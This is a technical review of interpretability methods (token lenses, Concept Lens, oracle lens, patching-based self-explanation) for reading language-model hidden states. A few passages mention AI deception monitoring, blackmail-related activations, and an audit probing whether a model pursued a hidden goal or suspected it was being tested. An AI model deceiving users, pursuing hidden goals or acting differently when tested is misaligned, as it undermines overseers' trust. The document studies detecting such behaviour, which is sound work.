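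Their template lens, which has one direction for each whole word, did about equally well for words of every length. When the researchers swapped its Tchaikovsky and Beethoven directions, the model changed its answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Swapping the Jacobian lens's "tch" and "beeth" directions did not have this effect.

A list of tokens can also fail to express some simple concepts. Many models split numbers into single digits, so they have no single token for 22. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* argues that a model that computes 22 as an intermediate step probably still has one direction for it. A token lens could then show at most a "2".

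### How the template lens works

Gurnee and colleagues started with a list of about 12,700 common words. For each word $w$, Claude wrote short passages that led up to the word and stopped just before it, without using it anywhere. The researchers ran the model on these passages and averaged the hidden states at the last position to get $\mu_w$. The word's direction at that layer is

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

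where $\mu$ is the average state over the passages for all the words, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of those states, and $\lambda I$ is a small term that keeps the inverse stable. To read a state, the lens takes its dot product with every word's direction and sorts the words by score.

The inverse covariance gives more weight to unusual differences. Suppose the states before "photosynthesis" differ from the average by 2 in each of two coordinates, and the variance is 100 in one coordinate and 1 in the other. A difference of 2 is ordinary in the first coordinate and large in the second. Dividing by the variances turns (2, 2) into (0.02, 2), so the lens relies almost entirely on the second coordinate.

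The link to the Jacobian lens is Stein's lemma, which Yan and colleagues also use in their analysis of that lens. For Gaussian states $x$ and a smooth function $g$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[g(x)(x-\mu)]$$

Let $g$ be the probability that the model outputs $w$ next. The left side is then the average effect on that probability of a small change in the state, which is close to what the Jacobian lens computes. On the right side, states in which $w$ is likely get the most weight, so the result points in roughly the same direction as $t_w$. Real states aren't Gaussian, and the probability depends on more than one state, so this only suggests why the two lenses might behave similarly.

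The template lens also shares a weakness with the tuned lens, because both learn from correlations. Its direction for "red" reflects whatever is usually true of a state when the model is about to output "red", including early signs that the answer will be a color. Gurnee and colleagues found that in early layers it sometimes returned the answer to a question instead of the intermediate step needed to reach it. A few words also appeared in many readings where they made no sense, and the researchers filtered these words out by hand.

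The lens can only return words from its list. Gong and colleagues built a version with 38,400 concepts and tested it on 2,400 questions whose middle steps were longer than one token. The list contained only 25.7% of those steps, and the lens ranked the right concept in its top ten for 21.7% of the questions, so most of its failures came from gaps in the list rather than from the state.

### Building a direction for any phrase

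Gong and colleagues developed Concept Lens to avoid a fixed list. It first takes high-ranking tokens from an existing lens, such as "black", and has the model complete them into phrases, with the original prompt as context. It then inserts each candidate into a fixed text that contains an instruction to remember the concept, followed by a statement that the capital of France is Paris. It subtracts the usual values from the model's states at the later words of this text to get a direction for the candidate. Finally, it ranks these directions and ordinary tokens together against the original state.

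This method picked the right direction for at least 98% of the 500 split words in every model. Averaged over five models, it placed the right concept in the top ten for 36.6% of the 2,400 questions when built on the Jacobian lens and 54.5% when built on the R-lens.

The proposals are a possible source of error because the model has the prompt as input when it generates them. Given the prompt and the correct first token, it completed the concept correctly in 89.9% of cases without access to the hidden state under study. Evidence about the state therefore has to come from the ranking, not the proposals. The ranking does seem to depend at least partly on the state, since it shifted toward the concept from a paired question when the researchers substituted that question's state and kept the candidates fixed.

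Swapping the directions also changed the models' answers. Gong and colleagues counted a swap as clean if the new answer entered the model's top ten and the old one left it. Between 16% and 59% of Concept Lens swaps were clean, depending on the model and the underlying lens, compared with 1% to 10% for their version of the template lens. Gurnee and colleagues got much better results from template swaps on Claude. The two groups used different models, word lists and measures of success, so it isn't clear how well template directions match the ones models use.

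### Who did what to whom

Even if a lens returned every concept in full, a list of tokens would not express how those concepts relate. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the Hugging Face website, applies the Jacobian lens and the logit lens to Gemma 3 4B with a prompt about the animal that spins webs. The Jacobian lens ranks "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24 and then shows words such as "legs" and "claws". The logit lens shows "spider" and "legs" after layer 26 and "eight" at layer 29. We read this as "a spider has eight legs" because we already know that it does, but a text about eight spiders on the legs of a table could produce the same three words.

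Binding means working out which concept fills which role. It matters most when two statements use the same concepts but mean different things. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, give the example of a model that plans to deceive the user and a user who plans to deceive the model. Someone monitoring a model for deception would need to tell these apart, but a list of tokens could contain the same words for both.

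The researchers tested whether the part of the state that the lens can read contains the missing information. They wrote sets of sentences in which the same person either acts or is acted on, as in "The doctor treated the nurse" and "The nurse treated the doctor". They varied the word order and grammar so that position didn't indicate the role. They then split each state into a lens part, built from a few of the Jacobian lens's token directions, and a remainder.

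A linear probe trained on the full state identified the role almost perfectly in all three models tested (Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT). A probe trained on the lens part was close to chance and did worse than one trained on a random subspace of the same rank. This comparison may be slightly unfair because the lens part uses different directions for each sentence, while the random subspace stays the same, which probably makes the random subspace easier for a linear probe to use.

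A second experiment tested whether pushing the state along a "doctor did it" direction changes who the model represents as acting or only makes it more likely to answer "the doctor". Suppose that, when asked who treated someone, the model's log-odds of answering "the doctor" are +3 if the doctor did the treating and −3 if the nurse did, a gap of 6. A push that only favors the answer might add 2 to both, giving +5 and −1, which leaves the gap at 6. A push that changes who the model represents as acting should raise the −3 a lot and the +3 very little, so the gap shrinks. Reversing this push should also shrink the gap, by lowering the +3.

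Dawlah and colleagues found that the pushes changed the answers of two of the three models. But the pushes shrank the gap no more than equally large pushes along control directions, such as one for a person who wasn't in the sentence. The tested directions seem to affect a model's answers about roles without changing how it assigns them.

The third experiment removed the ten most active lens directions from the state, which damaged binding in Gemma-3-27B-IT but not in the other two models. Gemma-3-27B-IT is the only one of the three described as instruction-tuned, and it is also larger than the other Gemma, so we can't tell from this experiment which difference matters. The result suggests that lens directions play some part in binding in at least one model, but a list of tokens can't show what that part is.

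### Reading whole phrases

A phrase can express a relation that a list of words can't. Gurnee and colleagues' oracle lens describes a state in short phrases that nobody has to list in advance. It uses two additional models trained for Claude Haiku 4.5. The reconstructor learns to turn any phrase into a direction like those of the template lens, and the oracle proposes phrases for a given state. Reinforcement learning rewards the oracle when a nonnegative weighted sum of the phrases' directions comes close to the state.

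On the blackmail emails, where the Jacobian lens returned "black", the oracle's phrases included "blackmail him by revealing" and "personal leverage over him". On code with a bug, they included "delete keys while iterating", which describes the mistake. At most positions the phrases read like the text about to follow, but at periods, line breaks and other boundaries they often read more like comments on the situation.

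On average, the phrases explained 31% of the variance in whitened states (states rescaled so that every direction varies equally). Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the oracle lens's output contains less invented content than a natural language autoencoder's, because they trained the reconstructor first and then kept it fixed, so training the oracle couldn't establish a private code between the two. They didn't test whether the output does contain less invented content.

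Even so, the reward can only catch errors that change the reconstructor's output. If "leverage over him" and "leverage over her" have nearly the same direction, the oracle scores equally well with either, and the pronoun may be a guess from context. The same could happen with "the model deceives the user" and "the user deceives the model". Because phrases seem to specify who did what, they need a binding test like the one Dawlah and colleagues ran on the lens part.

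The resources required are another obstacle. Gong and colleagues estimate that an oracle lens for a single layer takes 2,000 to 4,000 hours on an A100, a data-center GPU. They estimate 20 to 30 hours for the template lens, plus $1,500 to $2,000 to generate the passages. Calibrating Concept Lens for all 52 layers of Qwen3.6-27B took 0.1 hours, starting from an existing Jacobian lens or R-lens.

### Concepts with no word of their own

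When a concept has no common name, or has one that doesn't appear in the lens's output, the lens may show it as a group of related words. Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 read lists of 80 words and checked which reached the Jacobian lens's top 25 at any of the middle layers. When the words were unrelated, about six of those already read appeared at any given point in the list. When they all came from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 appeared after the model had read the first few, including words it hadn't read yet.

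Gurnee and colleagues think the model was representing the category, which the lens shows as many separate animals. It probably wasn't representing 80 animals individually. So "whale" in a reading may reflect a representation of sea creatures in general, and interpreting it as whales in particular would be too specific.

At other times the nearest label is in an unexpected language. The review of Anthropic's paper reports that, in preliminary results from Qwen 3.6 27B, Chinese characters meaning "what does this mean" became active on ambiguous sentences and seemed to affect how the model processed them. English has no single token for that idea, and a researcher who ignored the Chinese tokens would have missed it.

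Concept Lens can find some of these ideas as phrases. Gong and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B two versions of a puzzle, one of them contradictory, and the model answered "Noor is the youngest" to both. For the contradictory version, the top concept was "contradiction between the statements". In another pair, the same remark appeared in two conversations, and "humour or irony" ranked 3rd where the remark was sarcastic and 4,930th where it was sincere. The difference in rank shows that the states differ in a way related to the phrase, but these are chosen examples and don't measure how often the method succeeds.

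A list of tokens can also be too vague to answer a specific question. In a test of automated auditing, Gurnee and colleagues asked an AI investigator whether a model had recognized that its wrong answer achieved a hidden goal, and whether the model suspected it was being tested. The Jacobian lens returned "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the investigator called suggestive but far from conclusive. An investigator using a natural language autoencoder scored much higher on this case. But the correct answers came from earlier work with the autoencoder, so the test can't establish whether the lens missed something real or the autoencoder's explanation was false.

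### Does an English token mean that the model works in English?

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky et al., 2024) reports the best-known case of an unexpected label. It tested Llama 2 models, whose training data was about 90% English, on tasks with a one-token answer in another language. In one task, the model saw four French words with their Chinese translations and then had to translate "fleur". The right answer is 花, but the logit lens ranked "flower" first in the middle layers.

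In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the readings went through three stages:

| Layers | Logit lens reading |
|---|---|
| 1–40 | Close to uniform over the vocabulary (about 14 bits of entropy, of a possible 15) |
| 41–70 | Mostly the English word |
| 71–80 | Mostly the Chinese word |

One explanation is that the model translates "fleur" into English and then into Chinese. Wendler and colleagues prefer the other explanation, that the middle layers hold a concept of a flower that isn't specific to any language, and that the English token is the closest label for it.

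To support this, they measured how much of each state lies in the directions that $W_U$ reads. On their scale, a token's own row in $W_U$ would score about 100% on average. The states scored only about 20% until layer 70, so they contained much besides the English word. But the score rose only to about 30% in the last layers, where the model had clearly settled on a Chinese word, so a low score doesn't rule out that the model had settled on an English word earlier.

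Tokenization may also favor English. When the task was to repeat a word, Chinese words appeared in the lens as early as English ones or earlier, while Russian, German and French words usually appeared after the English ones. All the Chinese words in the study were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words. If a word has no token of its own, the lens can't show it whole, which may be why the English word appears first.

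The review raises another possibility, that the rows of $W_U$ for English tokens are longer. A token's score is proportional to the length of its row, and Wendler and colleagues found that lengths in Llama 2 averaged 1.52 with a standard deviation of 0.23. If two rows point in the same direction and the one of average length scores 20, a row one standard deviation longer scores about 23, which makes its token about 20 times as probable. The paper doesn't report whether English rows are longer.

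Causal evidence shows that the English labels aren't only an artifact of row length. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of "small", and the Jacobian lens returned "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. When they swapped the directions for these words for those of "long" and "longer", Claude's answer changed from the Chinese word for "big" to the one for "long". So Claude used something in the direction labeled "big" to find its Chinese answer.

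Yet the swap would work under both explanations, since a concept shared between languages would also lie partly along the English direction. A more informative test would use words that English merges. Spanish "saber" and "conocer" both translate to "know" in English, but French has separate verbs for them, "savoir" and "connaître". A model that passed on only the English word would confuse the two verbs when translating from Spanish to French. If it translates them correctly while the lens shows "know" for both, the state must contain more than the English word. Until someone runs such a test, "flower" in the lens output is better evidence that the model represents the concept than that it represents the English word.

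### Properties the model uses without naming

The concepts so far are ones the model might mention, but others affect what it writes and rarely come up as words. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 the same passage after asking it either for the next word, which had to be an adjective, or for that word's part of speech. The model answered both questions correctly. When it was asked for the word, "adjective" never appeared in the Jacobian lens's top ten anywhere in the passage, but when it was asked for the part of speech, words for "adjective" appeared in the top ten at three positions.

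The same was true of verb tense. "Past" was absent from the list when the model only had to continue a past-tense passage, but it appeared when the question was about when the events took place. The pattern also held for dialect, register, grammatical number and tone. For example, the model correctly continued a British text with "colour", but the name of the dialect was mostly absent from the list until the model was asked for it.

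A counting task shows that the difference is causal. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping every number in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the line break. When the model was asked how long a line was, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the lens at 20 positions. The same swap changed the answer to 65. When the model was asked for the first letter of the number, the swap changed its answer from "F" to "S".

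The model tracks line length in all three tasks, but it only represents the number in a form the lens can read when it has to report the number or reason with it. This isn't true of every property, since "Spanish" appeared in the readings of Spanish passages whether or not the task called for it.

The question can also make the list include a word that doesn't describe the text. When Gurnee and colleagues had the model imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python, "python" rose, just as "past" had when they had it imagine a present-tense sentence in the past tense. The output of a probe for Python code again hardly changed. If a researcher asks a model about a property and then finds its name in the lens, the name might not have appeared without the question.

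### How much of a concept can the lens read?

These results suggest that a model represents the same concept partly in a form it can put into words and partly in other forms. To compare the parts, Gurnee and colleagues recorded the state just before the model replied to "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They approximated the resulting vector $c$ as a sum of 16 of the Jacobian lens's token directions $v_i$, with no negative weights:

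$$c = \sum_{i=1}^{16} a_i v_i + r, \qquad a_i \ge 0$$

The sum is the lens part, and $r$ is the remainder. The lens part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

They then asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. At every token position, they swapped the chosen item for another along one part of the vector, and counted how often the new item reached the model's top five. They rescaled all the swaps to the same size. A separate experiment did much the same with the middle steps of 90 two-step questions, using 25 token directions and counting how often the implied answer came first.

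| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| The token directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The lens part of the concept's vector | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's lens directions held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The results in the first column are partly expected, because the lens's directions are by definition those that make the model more likely to say a word. The two-step questions are stronger evidence because the model has to use the concept to find a different word. The last row suggests that the remainder has its effect largely because later layers turn it back into the readable form. When the researchers prevented that, most of the effect disappeared.

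Variance measures how much the vectors differ, not how much information they contain or how much of it the model uses, so the lens can miss 93% of the variance without missing 93% of what the model thinks about a concept. The missed variance probably includes a lot of grammar and bookkeeping. Among sparse autoencoder features that the lens reads poorly, Gurnee and colleagues found ones for the loop variable in a piece of code and the first digit of a page range in a citation. The model still needs such information to write correctly, so tasks like continuing a text in the right tense can depend on information that the list of tokens doesn't show.

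### What a missing token shows

How much a missing token should change our minds depends on how often the lens would have shown it. Let $d$ be the chance that a concept appears in the reading when the state contains it, and $f$ the chance that it appears when the state doesn't. If the concept is missing from the reading, the odds that the state contains it change by the factor

$$\frac{1-d}{1-f}$$

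Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that the model is representing a particular phrase of several tokens. Gong and colleagues' template lens found such concepts 21.7% of the time. If it almost never shows absent concepts, then failing to find the phrase lowers our estimate only to 44%. With Concept Lens built on the R-lens, which found 54.5%, a miss lowers it to 31%. These hit rates assume that the model represented the concept in every question, which Gong and colleagues say they can't guarantee. If it sometimes didn't, the lenses are better than the figures suggest, and a miss is stronger evidence that the concept is absent.

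$d$ is close to zero for "past" when the model is merely continuing a text, so the word's absence is almost no evidence about whether the model is using the concept. $d$ is much higher for a single-token country name in the middle layers of a question about that country, so its absence is a reason to doubt that the model has the country in a form it could report. A researcher can estimate $d$ by trying the lens on similar prompts where a causal test has shown that the model uses the concept. Even when $d$ is high, a missing word is evidence only about that layer and position, and the model may still be using the concept in a form that doesn't correspond to a word.

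## Can a model explain its own hidden states without extra training?

A model can sometimes explain its own hidden states without extra training. If a researcher inserts a hidden state into a suitable prompt, the model can often name what the state is about, occasionally from as early as the third layer. But the result depends heavily on where and how strongly the researcher inserts the state, and wrong descriptions read as fluently as right ones. Even a correct description may contain facts that the model retrieved while writing it.

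### How self-explanation by patching works

Suppose we want to know what a model has made of the name "Diana, Princess of Wales" by layer 6. Self-explanation by patching takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the name (the source prompt) and save the hidden state at one layer and position, here layer 6 and the last token.
2. Write a target prompt that calls for a description and has a placeholder for the thing to describe. One such prompt gives "Syria: Country in the Middle East" and two similar entries, then ends with "x".
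3. Run the model on the target prompt up to a chosen target layer. Overwrite the placeholder's state there with the saved state, multiplied by a scale if necessary.
4. Let the remaining layers run, and generate text as usual.

In symbols, step 3 is

$$\bar h_{l^*,t^*} \leftarrow s\,h_{l,t}$$

where $h_{l,t}$ is the saved state, $s$ is the scale, and the bar and stars mark the state, layer and position in the target run. The model no longer has access to the source prompt, so anything about Diana in the description must come from this one vector or from the model's weights.

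Two groups published the method in early 2024. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu et al., 2024) presented it as a general framework that includes the logit lens. The logit lens is the case where the target layer is the last one, so only the final normalization and $W_U$ remain and the target prompt makes no difference. With an earlier target layer, the model's own later layers do the conversion that the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens approximate with a matrix. *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) put the placeholder in a user's message and started the model's reply with "Sure, I'll summarize your message:".

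### What states from different layers yield

Ghandeharioun and colleagues first tested whether patching could reveal a model's next token before the final layer. Their target prompt repeated a few random tokens, each followed by an arrow and the same token again, which encourages the model to repeat whatever the placeholder contains. In four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, patching recovered the final prediction from layer 10 onward more often than the logit lens or a linear map trained to imitate the final state. In the first ten layers, patching did about as badly as the logit lens, and the trained map did slightly better.

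Early states gave more interesting results when the researchers asked for a description of a name. This is what Vicuna 13B, a chat model based on Llama, wrote for "Diana, Princess of Wales":

| Layer | Description | What it fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom | Wales |
| 3 | A country in Europe | Wales |
| 4 | A title held by female sovereigns or queens consort | Princess of Wales, as a title |
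| 5 | A title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales | Princess of Wales, as a title |
| 6 | Diana, the first wife of Prince Charles | Diana |

The description covers more of the name at each stage, as we would expect if early layers assemble names from their last token backward. Before that process finishes, the model describes something else. At layer 1, it described the state at the end of "Paris Hilton" as a type of pasta, apparently because it completed the fragment "ton" as "rigatoni". Pythia 12B described the layer-1 state for "Titanic" as Apple's cloud storage service.

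These errors are harder to notice than the logit lens's "Garland" because they are sensible descriptions of the wrong thing, and a reader who didn't know the source prompt would have no reason to doubt them. They also contain some information about the state, since "ton" is the last fragment of "Hilton".

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested whether a model could state a subject's attributes from its hidden state. They took the state at the subject's last token, such as "States" in a passage about the United States, and inserted it in place of x in prompts like "The largest city in x". Averaged over source layers, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, gave the right answer within 20 tokens for 18% of questions about star constellations and 92% of questions about whether a substance is solid, liquid or gas. Accuracy was highest for early and middle source layers and fell in later ones, which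 the researchers attribute to states shifting toward predicting the next token.

Chen and colleagues found the opposite trend with short texts from a simulated game world. They took the hidden state at the last mention of an object and asked Llama-2-70B-Chat to choose between two descriptions of the object's condition. Accuracy rose from about 60% to 80% as the state came from later layers. One likely reason for the difference is that the model needs more layers to collect what has happened to an object in the story than to identify a country's largest city, which depends only on the country's name.

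### How much depends on the target layer and the prompt?

Inserting a state late in the target run causes two problems. The first is that the placeholder's original states remain in all the layers before the insertion, where later tokens can still attend to them. In the Vicuna experiment, the descriptions of "Paris Hilton" were correct at layers 5 and 6, but from layer 7 the model described the placeholder letter "x" instead, writing things like "Placeholder for a variable or concept".

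Ghandeharioun and colleagues always used the same layer as source and target in that experiment. Across 400 names, the descriptions became more similar to Wikipedia's over the first five layers and then slowly less similar. This decline doesn't show that later states contain less information about the name, because the target layer changed along with the source layer.

The other problem is that inserting a hidden state at a late layer may leave too few layers for the information to reach the last token, where the model generates its answer. Chen and colleagues think this is why their method worked better when they inserted states before layer 20 of Llama-2-70B-Chat's 80 layers. They used layer 3 for their main experiments.

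Published success rates often count an answer as correct if any target layer produces it, but a researcher who doesn't know what a state encodes can't tell which target layer gives the right answer. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, repeated the attribute test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using six kinds of fact. The average success rate was 38% when they allowed every target layer, and about 10% when they took states only from layer 15 and inserted them only at the start of the target run. The 38% also averages over source layers 1 to 15, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole difference.

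The wording of the target prompt matters less in some tasks than in others. In the next-token test, five random sets of repeated tokens gave similar results, especially in later layers, but a prompt without examples did worse. Prompts that give instructions require a model that follows them. In the game-world test, 27% of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's replies gave neither of the two permitted answers, compared with 4% for the 70-billion-parameter model. When Chen and colleagues left out such replies, the models did about equally well. A small model may therefore fail to describe a state because it didn't follow the instructions, rather than because of the state itself.

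### Describing sparse autoencoder features

The scale is especially important when the inserted vector is a feature from a sparse autoencoder, because a feature is only a direction and the researcher has to choose the vector's length. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) inserted features from Gemma 2B into the question 'What is the meaning of the word "X"?' They found that the answers contradicted each other at low scales and became generic at high scales, for example "a word, phrase, or sequence of words used to refer to something specific".

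The structure of the model suggests why. If a feature's vector $v$ goes in at layer $l^*$, the state at the placeholder after layer $m$ is

$$s\,v + \sum_{k=l^*+1}^{m} f_k$$

where $f_k$ is what layer $k$ adds. Each layer normalizes its input, so the sizes of these additions don't grow in proportion to $s$. Suppose $v$ has length 1 and the additions have a combined length of 50. With $s=1$, the feature makes up very little of the state. With $s=5{,}000$, it makes up almost all of it, and the later layers' additions hardly register. Neither resembles the states on which the model trained.

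Kharlapenko and colleagues looked for a way to choose the scale without knowing the right answer. One measure, self-similarity, is the cosine similarity between the feature's direction and the layer-16 state at the last token of the prompt. It shows whether the feature has reached the place where the model begins its answer, but it continues to rise after the answers have become generic. The other measure is the entropy of the model's prediction for the first word of the answer, which is low when the model strongly favors a few words. It often has a local minimum near the best scale, typically between 30 and 50, but its lowest value overall is usually at a scale that is too small. They normalized both measures and combined them:

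$$\text{score}(s) = \alpha\cdot\text{self-similarity}(s) - (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{entropy}(s)$$

After discarding explanations with low self-similarity, researchers compared the three highest-scoring explanations for each feature with labels that GPT-3.5 had written from texts on which the feature was active. The two methods agreed on about 54% of features, with Llama 70B as the judge.

The researchers also checked 100 disagreements by hand. When they accepted explanations that gave a word's meaning without naming the word, only self-explanation was right in 33 cases, and only the GPT-3.5 label was right in 9. Under a stricter standard, the figures were 20 and 21. GPT-3.5 had seen only a few examples per feature, so these results don't show that self-explanation matches a good automatic labeling method.

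The model often failed to explain features that respond to spelling instead of meaning. For example, it described a feature active on words beginning with "Char" as a gift, presumably from "charity", or as something charming. Asking the model to repeat "X" four times worked better for such features because that prompt elicits the word itself. Both prompts failed on a feature for "Sara" and "trace" even though its self-similarity was high, so checking self-similarity can't detect every failure.

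Later work confirms that models often describe features poorly without extra training. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tried five scales for each feature with Llama-3.1-8B and kept the best explanation. A language model rated these explanations 40 out of 100 for similarity to the reference labels. Explanations from a model trained to write such labels scored 76, and copying the label of the most similar feature in the training set scored 59.

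### Fixing the input instead of the model

The low scores could mean that the model can't describe its own states, or that the researcher is giving it the states in the wrong form. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, tested this by keeping the model frozen and training only a small adapter, which converts the vector before insertion. Their simplest useful version has a scale and a bias vector:

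$$f(h) = \alpha h + b$$

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that is 4,097 trained numbers. They asked the model "Tell me about" followed by a Wikipedia topic, took its hidden state just before the reply, and subtracted the average over topics. They then measured how often the generated description was closer to the right topic than to any other, giving each method six attempts per topic.

| Adapter | Training data | Right topic first |
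|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.3% |
| Scale and bias | Sparse autoencoder features | 8–9% |
| Scale and bias | Other Wikipedia topics | 79.4% |
| Full matrix and bias | Other Wikipedia topics | 93.7% |

So the frozen model could describe most of these states once they were in the right form. Larger models still needed an adapter. In Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, descriptions generated without a trained adapter placed the right topic in the top 100 less than 2% of the time at every size.

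On sparse autoencoder features, the bias accounted for about 85% of the adapter's improvement in predicting labels. Similarly, the tuned lens's bias can supply common words by itself. When Pepper and colleagues gave the adapter a zero vector, the model wrote generic descriptions in the style of the training labels. But a constant bias can't produce a different correct topic for each state, so the 79.4% result must depend on the states.

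Without the adapter, the model described a feature for event handlers in code as a small hill at one scale, a device that reports events at the next, and a formal meeting at a third. With the adapter, the descriptions were correct at all three scales. The researchers point out that they picked this example. In a broader test on Llama-3.3-70B, they generated texts from each description and checked whether the feature was active on them. The feature was active on 48% of the texts generated from untrained descriptions, 50% of those from the original labels and 70% of those from the best adapter's descriptions. So in that model, untrained descriptions were about as good as the existing labels when the researchers could choose among six scales.

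### Can patching recover the middle step of a question?

The spouse of the performer of "Imagine" is Yoko Ono, and the unstated middle step is John Lennon. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used patching to look for such steps in six models. They first removed questions that a model could still answer without the song title or without the words "the performer of", because the model might be taking a shortcut on those.

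They then took states from two positions, the end of the song title and the end of the whole question, and inserted them into the prompt that contains the entry for Syria. A source layer counted as containing a name if inserting its state at any target layer produced the name in any of three attempts. The table covers questions the models answered correctly.

| Model | Layers | Middle step found at the title | Average first layer | Answer found at the last token | Average first layer |
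|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56% | 8.9 | 73% | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 49% | 7.7 | 71% | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 46% | 8.9 | 74% | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 63% | 27.1 | 86% | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 75% | 5.4 | 80% | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73% | 5.0 | 77% | 13.5 |

The middle step appeared first in every model, often in layers where the logit lens doesn't rank it near the top. Biran and colleagues conclude that early layers find Lennon, middle layers pass information about him to the last token, and later layers find his spouse. They found signs of this transfer in most questions when they blocked attention between the two positions or examined what reached the last token.

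They also propose that models fail when they find the middle step too late, because the later layers may lack the knowledge needed for the next step. In four of the six models, the middle step appeared later on average in questions the model got wrong, but in the other two it appeared slightly earlier.

Stronger evidence comes from back-patching, which takes a state from a later layer and inserts it at the same position in an earlier layer of the same question, so that the model can process it again. For 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and position, back-patching between at least one pair of layers gave the right answer. A 32-layer model has almost 500 such pairs, so some successes may be luck. But the successes clustered in particular layers, which luck alone wouldn't explain.

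Pepper and colleagues ran a similar search on 500 two-step questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly. The middle step appeared in at least one description for 56.4% of the questions without an adapter and 91.0% with one. They generated ten descriptions at every layer and token, so a 12-token question in a 32-layer model would have 3,840 descriptions. If the middle step's name came up by accident once in 5,000 descriptions, it would have a 54% chance of appearing at least once in those 3,840. The share of individual descriptions that contain the name is therefore more informative. Among questions where both methods succeeded, that share was 0.38% without the adapter and 4.26% with it.

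### Was the answer stored or looked up?

Neither experiment shows whether the state contained the name, because the explaining model may supply the fact itself, as with Michael Jordan and basketball. If the state at the end of the song title contains only "the song Imagine" and a researcher inserts it at an early target layer, the later layers can still retrieve the performer and output "John Lennon".

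Biran and colleagues' filter doesn't rule this out, because it removes shortcuts to Yoko Ono but not the association between "Imagine" and Lennon. Their back-patching results show that the concern is real, since the same state produced a correct answer after a second pass through earlier layers when the original run had not.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers after the insertion can add information, and claim only that an attribute can be decoded from the state with the help of those layers. This matters for their comparison with linear probes, which averaged 5% on companies' chief executives while patching averaged 48%. They kept only facts that GPT-J could already complete from the subject's name, so patching gave the model a chance to look each fact up. A probe can't name an executive who is missing from its training examples. The difference could therefore come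 entirely from the lookup.

The problem gets worse if the explaining model stores more facts than the model under study. Inserting hidden states from Vicuna 7B into Vicuna 13B generally improved descriptions of names, but some of the improvement may have come from facts stored in the larger model.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tried to separate information in the hidden states from the explaining model's own knowledge by teaching the two models different facts. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on biographies of invented people with invented countries, foods and sports, and inserted its hidden states into a copy that had not seen the biographies. The explaining copy got every attribute wrong. When they reversed the roles, so that only the explaining copy had seen the biographies, its descriptions were correct in 24% to 50% of cases, depending on the attribute.

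These percentages include lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values and the explaining model had one try per target layer. The zero in the first experiment is also hard to interpret, because the explaining model may have been unable to produce unfamiliar words, or the state may not have contained the attribute yet. A linear probe trained in a related experiment was right only 18% to 38% of the time. The reversed experiment is clearer, because the facts in its correct descriptions can't have come from the states. In the same study, the model answered more questions correctly by reading the source text than through patching, so success on such questions doesn't require information from inside the model.

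#### Controls that separate the two

Chen and colleagues' relevancy score compares the probability of each word $t_i$ in a description with and without the inserted state $h$:

$$r_i = P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i})$$

Here $I$ is the target prompt and $t_{<i}$ is the description so far. In "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", "Everest" should score high because it is unlikely without the state. "Tourist" should score near zero because the preceding words already make it likely. The score therefore helps identify facts that the model adds after naming the subject, but not facts it looks up before writing the first word. If the state for "Imagine" makes the model begin with "John", that word scores high whether or not the state contained information about Lennon.

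Comparing source layers can help with such cases. A researcher could insert the layer-1 and layer-10 states for "Imagine" at the same fairly late target layer, leaving few layers to look up the performer. If only the layer-10 state produced "John Lennon", the layers between 1 and 10 probably added that information. The layer-1 state might also fail because its encoding doesn't match the one late layers use, so the researcher should check that it can still produce the song's title there.

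The cleanest control is to ask about something that only the source prompt determines. Chen and colleagues' game-world test does this by asking, for example, whether a particular chest is open in a story the model can't read. The model can't know the answer from general knowledge, but it could still guess from how such stories usually go. Random guessing between two answers would be right half the time, so 60% accuracy at the early layers is weak evidence, and 80% at the later layers is much stronger.

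The same idea could be applied to a two-step question. The source prompt would state that an invented singer performed an invented song, then ask about the spouse of the song's performer, repeating the title. A second version would name a different singer. If the hidden state at the title in the question produced the right singer in each version, the model could not have looked the name up while writing the description.

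## Do trained explainers report the state or invent a plausible account?

Trained explainers do both. Their descriptions contain real information about hidden states, sometimes including facts that aren't in the model's input. The descriptions also contain many invented details, because training rewards a good guess and does little to teach explainers when to leave a detail out.

### Learning from questions with known answers

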